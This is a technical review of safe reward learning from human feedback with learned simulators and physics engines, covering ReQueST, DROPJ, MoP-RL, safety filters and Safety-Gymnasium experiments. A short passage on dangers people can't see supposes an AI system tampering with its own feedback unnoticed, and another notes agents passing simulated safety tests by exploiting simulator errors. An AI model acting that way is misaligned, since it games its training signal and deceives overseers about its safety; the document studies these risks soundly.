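In principle, designers can check a finished agent before deploying it by running it in a learned simulator and counting the accidents. Rahtz and colleagues couldn't do this because their simulator didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely.

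They checked the parts separately instead. They looked at grids of videos and used a keyboard to walk around in the simulator while watching a graph of the predicted reward. They learned the most from walking around, but it was too slow for comparing many models. The obvious automatic measure, the reward model's error on sketches it hadn't trained on, poorly predicted how well the agent would do. One reason was that the clips contractors sketched didn't necessarily contain the states the deployed agent would visit.

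In the end, Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" arena and seeing which did best, which they acknowledge would be impossible in the real world. Each run put a less well-tuned agent near a cliff, and under the rule that Ray and colleagues recommend, any falls would count as safety violations. Rahtz and colleagues' total for training includes only the contractors' mistakes. R2D2 had its own tuning runs, so the comparison with it may still be fair, but the claim that violations could come close to zero doesn't account for the tuning runs that the method needed.

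A sharper simulator would not fully solve this. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how learned simulators fail, points out that a simulated test is useful only if the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system under test and covers the conditions that matter. ReQueST's agent plans with the simulator, so testing it in the same simulator would hide the errors that mislead the planner. If the simulator wrongly shows solid floor beyond the edge, the agent will walk there in the test and still pass.

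### Learning from safe recordings only

The 2019 experiments did not show whether the simulator could learn without recordings of accidents. Rahtz and colleagues deleted every trajectory with a violation and repeated the whole pipeline with a new simulator, clips and sketches. The agent was about as safe as before in both variants. This is the paper's most encouraging result for safe exploration.

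ReQueST probably worked because the contractors penalised getting close to the edge. The simulator only had to show the edge getting nearer, which careful explorers had recorded many times, and never had to predict a fall.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show what can happen when a simulator has to predict events missing from its training data. They trained one on images of a small vehicle but left out any recording of the vehicle entering one of two forbidden regions. When they simulated driving into that region, the predicted images showed the vehicle jumping to a safe spot. A contractor watching such a clip would find little to mark as unsafe.

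Their remedy is to treat the unfamiliar as dangerous. Several networks predict the next state, and the program measures how much they disagree. It then scores each state as

min{ ℓ, κ(ε − u) }

where ℓ is negative if the state is a known failure, u is the disagreement, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The score is negative if either term is. In a simple driving task with 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures at all, the method correctly classified 93% of the states of one kind (safe or unsafe) and 95% of the other. ReQueST in 2022 had a single simulator and no such measure of doubt.

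Training a safeguard only on safe recordings worked less well in a harder task, where a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Without a safeguard, the arm failed in 41% of attempts. A safeguard trained only on successful runs reduced this to 28%, and one trained on failures as well reduced it to 20%. The arm succeeded about equally often with both, in 71% and 72% of attempts. The second safeguard's lower failure rate came mostly from more attempts running out of time before anything fell.

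Kazantzidis and colleagues advise including past failures or staged accidents in the recordings, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. This advice and the seemingly opposite finding by Rahtz and colleagues mostly concern different dangers. For a cliff, Kazantzidis and colleagues also count the states near the edge as the unsafe ones, which people can record without an accident. A wobbling stack is different because the last safe moment may look much like a success.

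Safe recordings can also be hard to collect. Twenty contractors could share the work in the arena because anybody can steer round it. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with flying a helicopter, which only a few experts can do safely. Ordinary exploratory flights also wouldn't be enough for aerobatics, since the unusual dynamics only appear during the manoeuvres.

If experts have to demonstrate the manoeuvres anyway, a designer could train a network to copy them, and Rahtz and colleagues agree that this takes less data. They favour ReQueST because an agent that copies can only be as good as its demonstrations, while a planner can in principle outperform the people who gave them. Their own agent left a third of the apples uneaten, so it doesn't yet demonstrate this advantage.

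### The porcelain cup

Penalising the approach to danger works only if there are steps leading up to it, and for the robot with the porcelain cup, described earlier, there are almost none. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that the robot could practise with plastic cups, but also that it may not need a warning. If carrying the cup with the gripper closed earns a high reward, the agent may stay so close to that behaviour that it never tries anything else. They add that this won't always work. In their own arena, the red blocks lie on the way to the apples, so an agent drawn only to apples will run into them.

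Control theorists have another way of looking at the problem. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, separate states where something has visibly gone wrong from earlier states where it is bound to go wrong whatever the robot does. Their program learns a value V for each state s that satisfies

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

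Here ℓ(s) is negative if the failure is already visible, and f(s, a) is the state the simulator predicts after action a. If V is negative, even the best actions end in failure. The robot checks V for the state its next action would produce and switches to a safer action if V is too low.

In a simulated test, an arm reached for a green block between two red ones and knocked the red ones over. A classifier that detected only fallen blocks triggered at step 28, when the red blocks were lying down. V had already turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip.

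V also scores danger differently from ReQueST's planner. The planner adds up rewards, so collecting an apple can offset a few steps beside a red block. V takes the minimum over time, so nothing that happens later can offset a failure. The minimum is the better rule for something like a cup, because the damage is permanent if it breaks.

The method still needs a simulator that can predict the accident. Nakamura and colleagues tested theirs on a real arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles, and their training data included 150 runs in which people deliberately spilled the sweets. The safeguard reduced a poorly trained policy's spills by 64%, but about a quarter of the runs still ended in a spill. Sweets are cheap enough to spill 150 times, but for porcelain the designers would still have to collect accidents with a substitute such as plastic cups.

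They could also make the robot more cautious whenever its simulator's predictions start to become inaccurate. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a safeguard that compares recent predictions with what the robot then observed, estimates the range of states the robot might be in, and assumes the worst of them. This should help when errors build up gradually, but it might react too late to protect the cup, because the first large error might be the cup falling.

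A firm grip and a slipping one may look identical in an image of 96 by 72 pixels. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) calculates how many safe transitions a safeguard must refuse because of such ambiguity, if it has to give the same answer whenever the simulator's internal representation is the same. If 200 out of 1,000 safe transitions share a representation with an unsafe one, a safeguard that blocks every unsafe transition in the data must also refuse at least those 200, or 20% of the safe transitions. Better training of the safeguard can't lower that figure, because the representation itself has to distinguish the two grips.

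### Dangers people can't see

ReQueST also assumes that people can recognise an unsafe state, or at least a wider zone around it. In the arena this was easy, since the edge is visible and the blocks are bright red. Rahtz and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for most tasks of current practical interest but may be too strong for future systems, particularly when it comes to tampering. An AI system might find a way to interfere with its feedback that is harmful because nobody can recognise it. The contractors would then sketch a high reward over the clip, and the method would teach the agent to do it. Rahtz and colleagues leave this problem to research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to help people judge behaviour they can't evaluate unaided.

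### Contact and other agents

The arena has the 3D view that Leike and Reddy had in mind for a test, but little of the physics. The agent moves over a flat floor, and the apples disappear as soon as it gets near them. The blocks are the only objects it can push, and pushing them is a violation. A simulator trained on safe recordings therefore has no examples of collisions to learn from, and no good plan depends on how a block slides or tips. Loading a dishwasher, which Rahtz and colleagues mention as an example of a real task, requires almost constant contact with objects. The robot has to press on them without breaking them, so a penalty for getting close to a plate would stop it from doing the job.

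The arena also contains no other agent, and the planner relies on this. It commits to 50 steps (0.8 seconds) at a time without using a new image, which does little harm when nothing else moves. Someone walking at a normal pace covers more than a metre in that time, and about 70 metres in the 50 seconds needed to compute the next plan.

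## Car racing with other cars on the track, 2026

Kazantzidis and colleagues added moving cars to a ReQueST-style experiment, but returned to Car Racing, the two-dimensional game seen from above. Their method, DROPJ (Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications), keeps ReQueST's learned simulator, reward model and planner, but gets its clips differently and asks the person different questions about them.

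### Playing inside the simulator

ReQueST runs an optimiser to find clips worth asking about, whereas in DROPJ a person drives the car inside the learned simulator with the arrow keys. The simulator predicts the next compressed state, a decoder turns it into an image, and the person uses the image to choose the next action. The person can leave the road on purpose because no real car is moving. All the clips for Car Racing came from ten episodes of about 30 seconds each.

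Each clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compute, so the person waited about 145 minutes for the 45 clips used for the ReQueST agent with the highest return (total reward over an episode), compared with 5 minutes of play in DROPJ.

The clips from human play were also more varied. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured variety with a score that is near zero when neighbouring states in a clip are nearly alike and rises as they differ. It averaged 25.6 for the human-driven clips and 14.4 for ReQueST's. On a map of all the states, the human-driven clips covered almost the whole area, while ReQueST's formed tight clusters.

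A few of those clusters lay where the person had never driven. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these are probably rare situations that the agent doesn't need to prioritise. This assumption is risky for a safety method, because a person can only stage the dangers they think of. ReQueST's perfect record in the navigation task came from finding a trap that ordinary behaviour never reached. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest running a few rounds of ReQueST's optimiser after the human play to fill such gaps, but didn't test this.

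To measure the effect of human play alone, they combined the human-driven clips with ReQueST's labels (good, unsafe and neutral). The return was higher than ReQueST's, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.06). Time spent on the grass did not differ. Playing in the simulator therefore saves time and may improve the driving, but it doesn't by itself make the agent safer.

### How a reason changes the label

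In ordinary preference learning, the training label is 1 if the person prefers the first clip, 0 if they prefer the second, and 0.5 if they find them equally good. In DROPJ, the person also says whether each of the two 20-step clips is safe. If only one is safe, the program records a preference for that clip. If both are safe, the person picks the better one or calls them equal. If neither is safe, the label is 0.5.

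The idea of asking for reasons came from the group's earlier method, which *How to train your agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) used to reduce unsafe actions during learning. That method collected reasons about single actions during the task, whereas DROPJ collects them about whole clips before deployment.

The designers choose a weight for each reason. In the main experiment, safety had a weight of 1 and every other reason a weight of 0.75. Suppose the car takes a sharp turn well in the first clip and barely moves in the second. Both clips are safe, so the label is 0.75. If the car in the second clip drives onto the grass instead, the label is 1. If the clips were in the opposite order, the labels would be 0.25 and 0.

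The reward model learns from these labels through the Bradley–Terry formula. If p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip and μ is the label, the penalty is

−μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p)

The slope of this penalty with respect to the gap in total reward between the two clips is p − μ. When the reward model scores both clips equally, p is 0.5, so the slope has a size of 0.25 for a label of 0.75 and 0.5 for a label of 1. At that point, the safety label of 1 pushes the rewards apart twice as strongly as the label of 0.75.

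At a gap of 1.1, p reaches 75%, which matches the label of 0.75, so training stops widening the gap for that pair. The safety pair still has a slope of 0.25 at that gap. Its slope shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap. A weight below 1 therefore sets a target for the gap between two clips, while a weight of 1 sets no upper limit.

Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives. Their proof shows only that safety labels produce a larger gradient when the model's predictions are uncertain. At p = 0.9, the safety label produces a smaller gradient, 0.1 compared with 0.15 for the other label, which now pulls the rewards back together.

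The theorem does not guarantee how the car will drive, which also depends on how many pairs of each kind the person judged, how the network generalises to new states, and whether the simulator predicts the road correctly. The planner still adds up rewards over the whole plan, so it can choose a plan that crosses the grass if that plan gains enough reward elsewhere.

The labels also lose some information about severity. If the car briefly leaves the road in one clip and stays on the grass throughout the other, both clips are unsafe, so the label is 0.5. This trains the reward model to treat the two clips as equally bad.

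### Less grass, lower return

*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference version of the work by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, has the cleanest test of the reasons. It compares two agents trained on the same kind of clips and the same number of answers. With weights of 0.75 and 1, the agent had an average return of 2,097 and spent no time on the grass. With both weights at 1, which amounts to using preferences without reasons, the return was 2,423 and the car spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass or kerb.

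Adding reasons to the preferences removed about 63 bad steps from each 1,000-step episode but reduced the return by 13%. The car slowed down in turns, where agents trained on plain preferences often failed to slow down and briefly left the road. Giving a reason added only about half a second to each answer. The differences in bad steps and return were both statistically significant, but each agent drove only ten episodes. An agent that left the road in one episode out of four would still have a 6% chance of staying on it for all ten.

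The comparison with ReQueST is weaker evidence about safety. ReQueST's reward model assigned 10 to a new patch of road and −1 to a step on the grass, so the penalty did little to keep the planner off grass that led to more road. A larger penalty might have made the ReQueST agent safer too, but Kazantzidis and colleagues don't report trying one.

Kazantzidis and colleagues tried 16 combinations of weights for DROPJ, and the safety weight mattered a great deal. Lowering it from 1 to 0.9, with the other weight still at 0.75, raised the time on the grass from zero to 11.7%. By the calculation above, a weight of 0.9 gives a target gap of 2.2, which a planner can make up by covering more road. The worst combination left the car on the grass for 79% of its steps. They learned this by running the agents in the actual game. Someone tuning the weights for a real car would have to use the learned simulator,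 where an agent can pass a test by exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

### Adding potholes and cars

Obstacle Car Racing is a harder version of the game that Kazantzidis and colleagues built. Potholes slow the agent's car down as if it had driven onto glue, and other cars move along the track. These cars steer towards the nearest patch of road, drive fairly slowly and slow down further for sharp turns, but they don't react to the agent's car.

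Kazantzidis and colleagues report how the work grew with each addition:

| | Car Racing | With potholes | With potholes and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes for training the simulator | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| Simulator training on one GPU | about 10 hours | 33 hours | 42 hours |
| Episodes played in the simulator | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Pairs of clips judged | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Average time per pair | 7.9 seconds | 8.7 seconds | 9.1 seconds |

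Adding potholes increased computing the most, partly because the versions with obstacles use larger images. Adding cars to the potholes took another 200 recordings, 9 hours of training and 500 judgements. In total, the person spent nearly four hours judging clips, compared with about an hour in the original game. These amounts are still practical, but the game is two-dimensional and has only two kinds of obstacle, potholes and slow-moving cars.

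Some of the extra judgements replaced those lost when the person had to skip clips because the simulator had produced something impossible or unreadable. Skipping is safer than giving blurred pictures a reward of 0, as contractors did in the 3D arena, because it doesn't teach the reward model that confusing scenes are harmless. But it leaves gaps in the training data. Collisions are rare in mostly careful driving, so a simulator is likely to predict them badly. If so, the person will skip many of the clips that matter most for training the reward model.

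With potholes alone, the reasons worked even better than in the original game. An agent with a weight of 0.75 for ordinary preferences and 1 for both grass and potholes was safer and had a higher return than one with all weights at 1. The agent with equal weights got stuck in potholes more often and lost time.

The main safety benefit of DROPJ didn't carry over to the version with other cars on the track. Both agents had returns slightly below 2,000. The one with the lower weight for ordinary preferences hit fewer cars but spent more time on the grass and drove into more potholes, and neither was better overall.

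Kazantzidis and colleagues give a plausible explanation. When comparing two clips without a collision, the person tended to reject the one in which the car was heading for an obstacle. Both clips counted as safe, so DROPJ recorded this warning about danger as an ordinary preference about driving style, and the weight of 0.75 weakened it.

A designer could add approaching danger as a separate reason, much as the contractors in the 3D arena penalised getting close to the edge. This is harder with moving cars, because distance alone doesn't determine the danger. The same gap may be safe behind a car that is pulling away but dangerous when a car is coming from the side. A 20-step clip lasts about 0.6 seconds at the speed the person played, which is little time to judge where two cars are going.

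### The carry-over effect

The weights let Kazantzidis and colleagues shift risk from one hazard to another. With every weight at 1 except grass, which they set to 0.98, the agent hit no cars and very few potholes, but it drove onto the grass more often to keep its distance. When they instead lowered the weights for potholes and cars to 0.98, the agent spent almost no time on the grass but hit more of both obstacles. The small change from 1 to 0.98 matters because it replaces an unlimited gap in reward with a target of 3.9.

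Lowering only the weight for cars made the agent hit more cars, as expected, but it also drove into slightly more potholes, even though their weight was unchanged. Kazantzidis and colleagues watched the episodes and found that collisions were pushing the agent's car into nearby potholes, which they call the carry-over effect. The effect was stronger when they lowered the weight for cars to 0.75, and the collisions then dragged the agent's car off its route.

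Conversely, with a lower weight for potholes, the agent drove into more of them and slowed down, and the other cars then ran into it.

In both cases, the weights describe how bad each hazard is on its own, but the actual harm from an accident depends on what it leads to. The label can't include this because it uses only the most serious reason present in either clip. If a collision throws the car into a pothole, the label records a collision. A planner with an accurate simulator could in principle predict that the car would hit the pothole, but DROPJ's planner looks only 15 steps ahead, or about half a second at the speed of play.

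This matters more in a 3D world with realistic physics, where a robot that bumps into a shelf may knock down a glass, and someone may then step on the broken pieces. Designers who set a separate penalty for each accident would have to know such chains of events in advance, or check long rollouts for them. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest using standard weights for common tasks and having human operators adjust them, or having a program search for good weights. The program would have to count accidents safely, so it would also depend on the simulator.

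### How demanding the other cars were

The other cars follow a fixed script, so a single-agent simulator can treat them as part of the environment. People in traffic would react to the agent's car, and Obstacle Car Racing doesn't test that.

For each next state, the simulator predicts a mixture of seven bell curves and draws a sample from it. This would help with less predictable agents. If another car might go left or right, the simulator can generate either outcome instead of a blurred average. But the scripted cars nearly always keep to the road, so the experiment gives little information about how well this works.

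Kazantzidis and colleagues also kept a minimum distance between the cars and between the potholes to limit the amount of training data and to avoid crowded scenes in which crash rates would be hard to interpret. The carry-over effect would probably be worst in crowded scenes, since a car that swerves or bounces off one vehicle could then hit another nearby.

The original Car Racing task doesn't require a very accurate simulator. When Kazantzidis and colleagues trained one on 25 recordings instead of 600, the simulator could barely render turns, yet the DROPJ agent performed only slightly worse. The agent had still learned to stay on the road, which was enough for this task. Performance collapsed with 10 recordings. Obstacle Car Racing normally needed more data because the simulator also had to predict where the obstacles would be.

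The reward model had probably learned a shortcut, treating grey as good and green as bad. The agent still drove well after Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but it drove much worse when they changed both. In a 3D scene, a change in lighting can alter every colour at once, so a reward model that relies on colour could fail at dusk even if the simulator predicts every movement correctly.

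### Wrong answers and past failures

DROPJ was robust to mistakes about ordinary preferences. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the agent still stayed almost entirely off the grass. Such a mistake can only move a label between 0.25 and 0.75. Agents trained on plain preferences got much worse, because each mistake moved a label all the way between 0 and 1.

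Mistakes about safety were far more damaging. The DROPJ agent was somewhat resistant when up to 10% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong, but its safety collapsed above about 15%. Simple averaging doesn't explain such an early failure, because if 15% of otherwise identical pairs were labeled 0 instead of 1, the average would be 0.85, which is still above the weight for ordinary preferences. Perhaps the network learned individual wrong labels and extended them to similar states.

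Kazantzidis and colleagues then asked a second person to judge all 600 pairs from Car Racing, including some that weren't needed to train the best agent. Both people skipped 172 pairs, or 29%, because of simulator errors or ambiguous scenes. Among the pairs they both judged, their answers conflicted on only 2% of those with an unsafe clip, compared with 23% of those in which both clips were safe. An agent trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass and earned nearly the same return.

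The 2% figure leaves out 32 pairs with an unsafe clip that one person judged and the other skipped. Counting these as disagreements would raise the rate to 12%. Skipping a pair does less harm than labeling it wrongly, so these skips don't cast doubt on the agent's safety, but they do show that the two people often differed on whether a clip was clear enough to judge. Both people shared a good understanding of the task, so their results can't show how a larger group of paid contractors would perform.

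How the two people judged borderline cases affected how their agents drove. The second person treated most of these cases as safe, whereas the first marked them unsafe or skipped them, and the second person's agent drove close to the grass slightly more often. This difference could matter a great deal next to a real cliff.

Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe states during training for DROPJ and the other methods that learn inside the simulator, compared with roughly 50,000 steps on the grass for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The claim that DROPJ is completely safe during training also needs a qualification, because their count excludes the recordings they made beforehand, in which they sometimes drove unsafely on purpose. Rahtz and colleagues counted contractors' falls as violations, and under that rule the unsafe steps in the recordings would count too.

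DROPJ needs such recordings because its simulator has to show the person what an accident looks like. Kazantzidis and colleagues acknowledge that large numbers of recordings and qualified users may be hard to obtain outside big industrial laboratories.

### Other successors of ReQueST

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to combine ReQueST-style feedback on hypothetical behaviour with both realistic 3D physics and other agents. No later work seems to build on DROPJ. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest a navigation task with a real robot as a possible next step.

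The other direct successor is MoP-RL (model-based preference-based reinforcement learning), which applied ReQueST's idea to preferences three years before DROPJ. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) gets its clips from the planner with little extra work. To choose an action, the planner draws many random action sequences, simulates them, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and draws the next batch around them. After several rounds, its plans range from poor ones to the one the reward model currently ranks highest. The program saves some plans from each round and asks a person to compare the pairs that should be most informative. If the highest-ranked plan is bad, the person can correct the reward model.

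Liu and colleagues tested this in two mazes and two simulated robot tasks. In one robot task, a one-legged robot learned a backflip. In the other, a robot arm had to reach an itch on a person's arm and press on it gently. The second task is the closest any direct successor has come to putting a robot with realistic physics next to a person. But the robot received only the direction and distance to the itch and the force of its own touch, so the task didn't test whether it could predict what the person would do.

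MoP-RL's savings also depend on which episodes are counted. In the simpler maze, it succeeded every time after 30 training episodes, while PEBBLE, a method that learns from preferences without a simulator, needed 200. Before that, MoP-RL had used 1,000 episodes to train its simulator, and PEBBLE had used 150 for exploration without feedback, which brings the totals to 1,030 and 350. With the robot arm, the totals were 2,508 for MoP-RL and 250 for PEBBLE, although MoP-RL's agent earned more reward. Liu and colleagues argue that the simulator is worth training because it can serve many users with different preferences.

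The larger safety problem is how MoP-RL collects data for its simulator. In all but the simplest maze, it rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which is a poor rule for a robot touching someone's arm. Unlike ReQueST, MoP-RL also acts in the environment while the reward model is still learning. All the preferences came from a program that never made mistakes. Liu and colleagues leave tests with people and in safety-critical tasks to future work.

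*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents Sim-OPRL, a method that avoids acting in the environment. It learns a simulator from existing recordings and collects preferences between simulated rollouts. It needed far fewer preferences than a method that collected them on the recordings themselves. One test simulates sepsis treatment, where trying out actions on patients would be unacceptable. Its approach to safety closely resembles ReQueST's, but its tests don't cover robots in a 3D scene.

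Other methods learn about safety from people without showing them hypothetical clips. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) learns a cost function, a separate measure of danger, from feedback on whole trajectories, including some from simulated driving. It collects the feedback between rounds of training, so the agent may already have done something dangerous by the time a person sees it. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) trains a policy directly from existing data with preferences and safety judgements, some of them from real people.

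In related work, Seo and colleagues tested their safeguard on a real robot arm while a person steered it through a game of Jenga. They trained the safeguard with failure labels on recorded images, though, so nobody judged clips of things the robot hadn't done.

Two projects from 2026 address the weakest parts of DROPJ, one of which is the skipped clip. *RENEW* (2026) addresses this by correcting the simulator itself, training it on people's preferences about which of two predictions is closer to the truth. With 1,600 labels, this reduced the errors of simulators that had already been trained. In its tests on small games, a program that knew the correct next state supplied the labels. A person could easily reject a car that vanishes, but might not know which of two plausible skids is right.

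In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a video simulator of 3D scenes on recordings of a real two-armed robot handling mugs, ropes, boxes and piles of small objects. A person can steer the simulated robot for more than ten minutes at 15 images per second on a single consumer graphics card. To keep long simulations stable, the researchers added a little noise to the earlier images during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect input like its own predictions.

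Robots trained on demonstrations people gave in this simulator performed about as well as robots trained on the same number of real demonstrations, so DROPJ's method of collecting clips looks feasible for tasks with a lot of contact. But these demonstrations show tasks done properly, and people using DROPJ would also have to show failures, such as dropping the mug. Whether the simulator would show the mug breaking depends on whether anyone had recorded that happening.

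## Learned rewards and safety tests in physics engines

A physics engine, unlike a learned simulator, can show a person what happens when a robot hits a shelf even if nobody has recorded such a crash. However, it only approximates the physics of contact.

### How an engine computes contact

An engine such as MuJoCo stores the position and velocity of every object and advances them in small time steps, by default 2 milliseconds. In each step, it adds up the forces that don't come from contact, such as gravity and the pull of the robot's motors. It then lists every pair of shapes that touch or overlap, and a solver works out the contact forces that keep them apart. For an object of mass m moving along a line, with time step h, the engine then updates velocity and position:

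v′ = v + h · (F + F_contact) / m

x′ = x + h · v′

The solver's part is the hardest. In a stack of blocks, the force under the bottom block depends on every block above it, so the solver has to find all the contact forces together. It also has to keep the sideways force at each contact at or below μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is a friction coefficient that the designer enters. MuJoCo treats this as an optimisation problem and lets objects sink into each other very slightly, which makes the problem easier to solve.

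### When a small change tips the cup

When a robot slowly pushes a straight-sided cup across a table, the cup slides if the robot pushes low and tips over if it pushes higher than w/(2μ), where w is the cup's width and μ is the coefficient of friction between the cup and the table. For a cup 6 cm wide and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the limit is 6 cm, so a push at 5.5 cm moves the cup safely and a push at 6.5 cm knocks it over.

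This is a problem for ReQueST's gradient search. The cup stays upright whether the robot pushes at 5.5 cm or 5.6 cm, so the gradient of "the cup falls" is zero there and can't guide the search towards a fall half a centimetre away.

Averaging the gradient over many runs doesn't help. Suppose the pushes vary evenly between 4.5 and 6.5 cm, so that a quarter of them tip the cup. Raising them all by 1 mm increases the share to 30%, but the gradient in each run is still zero, and so is the average. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of bias as a known weakness of learning from a simulator's gradients when there is a lot of contact. One remedy the paper discusses is to replace the jagged reward with a smooth approximation, which gives the search a direction but makes the height at which the cup falls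 less precise. Another option is to try many random actions and compare the outcomes, as the planner of Rahtz and colleagues did.

A reward model trained only on successful pushes has a related problem, because the danger of a fall isn't visible in advance the way a cliff edge is. A push at 5 cm looks no worse than one at 3 cm, so the model will probably rate a push at 7 cm highly too. Examples of falls would help it find the limit, but only for that surface. If the friction coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the limit drops to 5 cm, and a push at 5.5 cm that used to be safe now tips the cup.

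Designers can avoid part of this problem by using the physics engine to predict the outcome and having the reward model judge only whether the cup ends up standing or fallen, but then the engine's friction coefficient has to be accurate.

### Robots, hazards and a hidden cost

Much of the research on safe learning with contact uses one collection of MuJoCo environments, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which extends the earlier Safety Gym by Ray and colleagues. Its robots range from Point, which only turns and drives, through two cars to the four-legged Doggo and Ant. In the Goal task, the robot travels to a series of target positions. In Push, it moves a box to them, and in Button, it must touch whichever button is highlighted.

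On the way, the robot should avoid hazards (areas of floor), pillars (large fixed obstacles), vases (fragile objects that it shouldn't touch or move) and gremlins (moving objects). Other tasks impose a speed limit or a boundary. Some tasks give the robot only camera images, with or without a depth measurement for each pixel. *SafeDreamer* (2023), a method that plans with a learned simulator, used views from both the front and the back of the robot in this suite to give its planner more information. A rear camera would have helped in the ReQueST arena, where the simulator generated arbitrary positions for blocks outside the first frame.

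The suite has other agents only in a limited sense. *HASARD* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, points out that the moving hazards in such suites follow predetermined paths, so gremlins are scripted agents. Safety-Gymnasium also has robots in which several learning agents each control part of one body, and a pair of robotic hands that can be run the same way. These agents share a single reward, unlike the people a robot meets in a corridor, who have their own plans.

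For safe reward learning, the suite's most useful feature is that it reports danger separately from reward. At each step the environment returns a reward r and a cost c, which is typically 1 if the robot touches something it shouldn't and 0 otherwise. A standard safe-learning algorithm receives both and looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ r]  subject to  E[Σ c] ≤ d

where d is the permitted cost per episode. A researcher can instead hide c from the learner, make it learn about danger from feedback, and use the hidden cost only to count how often it went wrong.

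A robot that sits in a hazard for 30 steps adds 30 to the cost, even though it has entered an unsafe state only once. The limit d can also be high. Experiments with the Button task have used a limit of 40 in an episode of 1,000 steps, so a robot that collides 38 times per run counts as safe. This standard is much weaker than requiring that the agent never enter an unsafe state, though it may be a sensible way to compare algorithms.

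### Learning the cost from feedback

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) hides the cost from the agent. In its method, RLSF, an evaluator views some of the agent's episodes and judges whether each segment contains an unsafe state. Every state gets the label of its segment, and a network learns from these labels to classify single states. The cost is 1 for states that appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

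Treating every state in an unsafe segment as unsafe makes the learner too cautious when segments are long. If a robot bumps into a vase once in 1,000 steps and the evaluator labels the whole episode unsafe, the other 999 states count as unsafe too. Many of them will also appear in safe episodes, which corrects the error, but a harmless state that often comes just before a collision may still be classified as unsafe.

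Whole-episode labels were enough for tasks with a boundary or a speed limit. In one boundary task, the evaluator labelled about 890 episodes, which a person could do. But in Goal and Push, contact with an obstacle is so brief that the evaluator had to label every step. The Point robot's Goal task took 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps, or nearly 8 million labels. A program supplied these labels by reading the true cost. A person giving one label per second would need about 2,200 hours.

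With that much feedback, the trained agent did well in the Goal task, with an average return of 24.7 and a cost of 35.1, below the limit of 40. The best run of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that receives the true cost, had a return of 26.2 and a cost of 34.2. The gap was larger in Push, where the agent's return was 2.7 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 6.0.

Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function on the Point robot, using only features of the surroundings, and then reused it to train the four-legged Doggo without further feedback. In the Goal task, Doggo's return was 1.20 with the learned cost function and 1.45 with the true one, and its cost was slightly lower with the learned one.

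None of this kept the agent out of danger while it learned. Even if the agent had been as safe throughout training as it was at the end, the 7,892 labelled episodes would contain about 277,000 unsafe steps. Chirra and colleagues explain that the agent avoids places where the learned cost is too high, so it never discovers the error, but it enters places where the cost is too low, and the evaluator then labels what happened. The method therefore corrects the errors that matter most for safety through accidents.

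#### Why ranking is not enough

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026), a successor to RLSF, points out a weakness of the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula is good at ranking episodes, but a cost limit applies to their average cost. Suppose four episodes have true costs of 0, 5, 25 and 100, and the limit is 20. A model that predicts 0, 5, 25 and 30 ranks them correctly and even identifies the two that exceed the limit. But its predicted average is 15, while the true average is 32.5, so the policy seems safe. Such long tails are common because a robot that has hit one obstacle is often in a bad position to avoid the next.

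Their method, PbCRL, uses comparisons together with a safe or unsafe label for each episode. Ordinary training pushes the predicted cost of an unsafe episode above zero, the learned equivalent of the limit. PbCRL pushes it above a margin δ instead:

penalty = −log σ(Ĉ − δ)

Here Ĉ is the predicted cost and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a number into a probability. For an unsafe episode with a predicted cost of zero and δ = 1, the upward push is 0.73 instead of 0.5. Li and colleagues tested this on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and these are the results for the three with obstacles, as return / cost:

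| Task (cost limit) | True cost known | PbCRL | RLSF | Plain Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 24.3 / 27.0 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 | 4.1 / 41.9 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | −2.0 / 4.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 |

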